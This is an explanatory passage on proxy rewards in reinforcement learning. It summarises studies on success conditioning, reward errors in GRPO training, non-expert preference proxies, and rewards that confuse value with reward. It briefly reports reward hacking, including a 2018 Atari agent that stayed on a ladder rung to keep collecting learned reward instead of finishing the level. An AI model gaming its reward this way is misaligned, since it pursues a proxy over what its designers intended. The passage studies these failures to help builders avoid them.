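Developers can avoid setting a penalty by collecting a policy's attempts, keeping the successful ones, and training the policy to imitate them. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this never lowers the success rate if the imitation is exact. Each action's new probability is its old probability multiplied by that action's success rate and divided by the average success rate.

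How much it helps depends on what Russo calls action-influence:

I = (standard deviation of success rates / mean success rate)²,

where the policy's own choice of action causes the variation. At each state, I equals the relative gain from changing that one decision. It also equals the χ² distance between the old and new policies there. Suppose a policy chooses equally between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Its action-influence is 0.0001, so imitating successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%.

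A proxy definition of success can increase the gain. Russo showed that

gain from proxy / gain from target = √(I_proxy / I_target) × ρ,

where both gains are in target success and ρ is the correlation between the two success rates across actions. If the proxy has nine times the action-influence and ρ is 0.5, the gain is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as large. The following invented example has almost exactly these values. The policy starts by choosing each of four plans 25% of the time.

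| Plan | Target success | Proxy success | Probability after imitating target successes | After imitating proxy successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | 58% | 27.5% | 29% |
| B | 1.1% | 57% | 27.5% | 28.5% |
| C | 0.9% | 61% | 22.5% | 30.5% |
| D | 0.9% | 24% | 22.5% | 12% |

Imitating target successes raises the target success rate from 1% to 1.010%, while imitating proxy successes raises it to 1.015%. The proxy helps mainly because it strongly discourages plan D.

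The advantage applies only to one step. If builders repeat the proxy step, the policy gradually shifts to plan C, which has the highest proxy score. Target success peaks at about 1.022% after three rounds and falls below its original 1% on the twelfth. Twelve rounds of imitating target successes would have raised it to 1.08%. Once plan D is nearly gone, higher proxy success goes with lower target success among the remaining plans, so builders have to measure the correlation again as the policy changes.

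The formula assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out another advantage of a dense reward, which is that it gives the policy more successes to learn from. In 100,000 attempts, the policy would produce about 1,000 target successes and 50,000 proxy successes. Action-influence (I) depends on relative differences, so rare success doesn't by itself make it low.

A common proxy counts an attempt as a success if its score exceeds a threshold. Russo's example has 99 volatile options with an average score of 0.5 and one reliable option with an average of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.7, the reliable option passes 99% of the time and a typical volatile one 37%, so imitating successes favours the reliable option. A threshold that is too high favours lucky results from the volatile options instead. At 0.99, the reliable option passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6%.

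Builders can measure how far a training step moved the policy by comparing the old and new models on the successful attempts they already have. If success was judged by the target itself, they can use this measurement to estimate how much improvement to expect from the step. With a proxy, a large movement shows only that proxy success rates differ greatly between actions. To find ρ, builders still need target success rates for different actions.

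### Errors that speed up training

Policy gradient methods such as GRPO also respond to how likely an answer is, so an accurate reward isn't always the fastest to learn from. Shang and colleagues studied a simplified policy that gives each answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the features of different answers are unrelated, an answer's score changes at the rate

probability × (reward − average reward).

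Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, while the mediocre answer's grows at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The mediocre answer soon dominates, and after that the policy changes very slowly.

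Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, the best answer's score grows at 0.020 and the mediocre answer's score declines slightly. The error helps the policy reach the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their classification includes these kinds of error:

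| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong reward for an answer, but still below the starting average | Benign, unless it is the best answer |
| Wrong reward for an answer the policy almost never gives | Benign for a limited period of training |
| Low reward for a mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one | Can be beneficial |
| Medium reward for a bad answer that is likelier than the best one | Can slow learning |
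| Higher reward for a bad answer than for the best one | Can cause reward hacking |

The proof assumes exact gradients and a single prompt. The result also depends on how similar the answers are, since learning the mediocre answer may help the policy find the best one if the two share features.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on language models by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two writing constraints at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, a form of constraint saturation. In that case, the model could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were similarly difficult, both rewards usually worked.

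In some exceptions, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward, even though one constraint was much easier at the start. Builders can measure the starting success rates by sampling answers before training, but these rates don't fully determine which reward will work. If the model never meets both constraints at once, it can't learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

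A second experiment tested whether the classification helps builders choose a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the gains with a separate gold model. Reward models are usually judged by how often they rank the better answer first. The experiment tested a new measure that excluded wrong rankings when the worse answers scored below the policy's current average. This measure usually predicted the gains better than the standard one, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Builders therefore still need a trial run to choose between reward models.

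### When proxy data reduce the need for experts

A proxy can also be useful even when the policy isn't trained to maximise it. In medicine, law and education, there is often a little feedback from experts and much more from non-experts. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza et al., 2025) gives conditions under which the non-expert feedback provably reduces the amount of expert data needed.

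Consider specialists as the experts and trainee doctors as the proxy. In this example, Zhu and colleagues' conditions amount to the following:

- **Similar cases stay similar.** If the trainees would give similar answers to two cases, so would the specialists. Formally, the distance between the specialists' answers is at most L times the distance between the trainees' answers, for some constant L.
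- **The trainees' range is wide enough.** Every pattern of answers the specialists give also occurs among the trainees, though perhaps for a different case.
- **A few numbers describe the answers.** A short list of coordinates can represent every pattern the trainees produce, with similar patterns close together.

The trainees can meet these conditions even if they are wrong about every case. With two treatments, for example, they might always recommend the one the specialists would reject. The model can still learn from the trainees which cases belong together, and then needs the specialists only to learn how to translate each trainee answer into a specialist one. That takes fewer examples because the translation has few inputs. If we divide each input into ten intervals, three inputs give 1,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion.

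The conditions fail if trainees treat two diseases identically but specialists treat them differently, because no translation can recover a distinction the trainees never made. Builders can look for such pairs in their expert data. Finding one disproves the first condition, but a small sample without any doesn't prove it.

### Rewarding the means as if they were the end

Trainees' mistakes can be harmless if a model learns to translate them, but a reward that mistakes progress for success can be harmful even when the mistake is small. Marklund and colleagues study rewards that combine a state's immediate reward with its value, meaning the reward it is expected to lead to. They write such a proxy, up to scale and a constant, as

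(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is the degree of confusion between the two.

The example has three states. The agent normally waits in a common state, where its reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where its reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where it receives a reward of M before returning to the common state.

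Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of 0.97 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1. Always moving on then earns an average proxy reward of 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state has the same effect, even though 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the goal.

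Marklund and colleagues proved that in this example even a slight confusion leads to the worst policy if ε is small enough and M is large enough. They expect similar problems when the agent can rarely return to the rewarding state but can easily stay in a promising state that earns little reward.

In a 2018 study of Atari games, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder to get a key that it needed to complete the level, and completing the level ended the game. Its reward model, trained on human feedback, also gave points for states that usually lead to success. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

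Human comparisons can easily produce this kind of reward, since people may prefer a move because of where it leads. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people judge single moves this way, a standard reward learning method recovers the value instead of the reward, even with unlimited data.

Builders can't easily measure β, and the researchers expect that real reward models won't fit their formula exactly. Builders can more easily check whether the agent can stay in a promising state and keep collecting proxy reward. Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to stay for that reward if builders know the true reward and add the progress estimate to it only as a difference between states. With γ = 1, the agent in the three-state example would get 5 points for entering the intermediate state, get nothing extra for staying, and lose the 5 points when it left.
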